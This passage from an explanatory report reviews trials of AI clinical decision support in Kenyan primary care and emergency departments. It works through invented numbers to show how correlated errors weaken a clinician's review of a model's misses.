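These are useful gains, though nearly half of visits still involved a treatment error. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the tool tells officers what their notes lack and the physicians judged the care from those notes. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

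OpenAI made the model and helped run the study. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, including two of the four corresponding authors. That is a reason to give more weight to a later randomised trial, which lists no authors from OpenAI, though three were from Penda.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed both groups' patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

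After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted and raw results differ in direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect which clinic patients attended. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and it is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

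The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that experts rated the notes of officers who had the tool higher on diagnosis and treatment. This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the earlier study, because better notes don't always mean healthier patients.

Nobody found a serious harm caused by the tool among the 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate of about one in 1,600, or slightly more because patients of the same officer aren't independent. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so its results don't apply directly to triage.

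Neither study tested a reasoning model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it replied quickly, and judged that speed mattered more than a reasoning model's better answers to hard questions. When warnings came late, officers had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. A model that scores higher on a test by thinking for longer could therefore be less useful in a clinic, although this would matter less with faster reasoning models.

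### Trials in emergency departments

No randomised trial of a reasoning model in an emergency department seems to have reported results by October 2026. The closest study, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), is an early-stage test of SHAKED in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. SHAKED is a decision-support system built on several language models, which may include reasoning models. It fitted safely into the department's work, but doctors used it less and less over the four-week pilot.

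Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes what may be the same trial and attributes the decline in use to exhaustion. If so, doctors stop using the tool when they are most likely to make mistakes. AI Consult was also underused at first, reaching only about 60% of visits when officers had to click a button to run it. Penda then made it run automatically.

AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), from supporters of Rambam hospital in Israel, gives a much more favourable account of a system called Shaked, apparently the same one. It claims shorter waits and describes three successes. In one, a young woman had symptoms that strongly suggested a stroke. The system flagged her recent complex dental work, which can lead to an infection affecting the facial nerve, and a specialist found inflamed gums and no stroke. The suggestion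 was right and spared her a CT scan, but the same suggestion could delay treatment for a patient who was having a stroke. Because the three cases were all successes chosen afterwards, they can't show how often that happens.

There is more evidence on other kinds of AI in emergency care. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study in which nurses with an AI triage tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The summary doesn't describe the tool as a language model. Randomised trials are also possible in this setting. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a randomised trial, conducted in four children's emergency departments, that used a model to predict which children would go into shock.

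Mehandru and colleagues argue that trials with people, though essential, are too slow to keep up with new models. GPT-4o, for example, was already old when the Kenyan results came out. But how tired doctors respond to warnings probably changes more slowly than the models do, so hospitals can still learn something about a new model from a trial of an old one.

### When a human check repairs errors

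Suppose a model misses 5% of emergencies and a clinician who reviews its decisions catches 80% of those misses. The share of emergencies that both miss is

5% × (1 − 80%) = 1%

The 80% has to be the clinician's success rate on the emergencies that the model missed. A hospital is more likely to know how often its clinicians recognise emergencies in general. The two rates are the same only if the model's and the clinician's errors are independent, and they often won't be.

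In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 emergencies have misleadingly reassuring signs. The clinician recognises 80% of the 1,000 emergencies and the model 95%.

| | 900 obvious emergencies | 100 reassuring ones | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Clinician would miss | 135 | 65 | 200 |
| Both miss | 1 | 27 | 28 |

The clinician now catches only 22 of the model's 50 misses (44%), and 2.8% of emergencies get past both. Even a correlation of about 0.2 between their errors almost triples the number of patients missed, compared with independent errors.

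The asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test shows how this could happen. A hurried nurse might, like the service, treat the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a good sign and overlook the slightly raised carbon dioxide. Disparaging notes also sway both models and physicians.

A check works best when the person has information the model lacks. A nurse at the bedside can see that the asthma patient is tiring, but a doctor who reads only the model's summary can't. Michigan Public describes a Kenyan clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound in a baby's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a defect she would otherwise have missed. The tool could prompt her but couldn't listen to the heart itself. A patient alone at home also has information the model lacks, but may not know what matters.

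The order of the decisions matters too. In Kenya, the clinician decides first and the model checks. With the same invented numbers, the clinician misses 200 emergencies and the model would flag 172 of them, so 28 would still be missed if the clinician acted on every flag. But the Kenyan officers followed red alerts fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Even if partly following an alert were always enough to catch the emergency, about 68 would still be missed, more than the 50 the model would miss on its own.

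Bean and colleagues cite a similar result with radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their reading of chest X-rays, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did, with or without its help. JUCM reports a study of emergency discharge notes in which physicians' edits made a model's drafts slightly less complete, lowering the average score from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5. The edited notes were still better than those the physicians wrote unaided.

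Acting on every flag also increases false alarms. If the clinician wrongly flags 10% of patients without an emergency and the model wrongly flags 20%, and these errors are independent, acting on every flag from either would produce false alarms in 28% of these patients.

The Kenyan trial also provides some evidence on bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If officers had followed those 42 as often as the rest, they would have acted at least partly on about 32 of them. Officers seem to have ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those involved alerts it considered safe.

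Neither Kenyan study deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. A trial would have to do so to measure how often they follow it, which is easier to justify with written cases than with patients. In the Oxford trial, two participants seem to have relied on the model because it sounded human, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A model's confidence is little help in spotting bad advice, since ChatGPT Health was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

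Using a model can also change a clinician's ability to catch errors. The share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the first Kenyan study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers improving their own practice, though the officers may also have learned which notes set off the alert. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could instead erode clinicians' skills.

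A hospital that relies on clinicians to check a model should therefore test them on emergencies that the model actually missed. Such cases are scarce when the model is good. A model that misses 2% of emergencies will miss only about 20 in 1,000. If clinicians catch 16 of those 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and the share of emergencies that both miss could be from about 0.1% to 0.9%.
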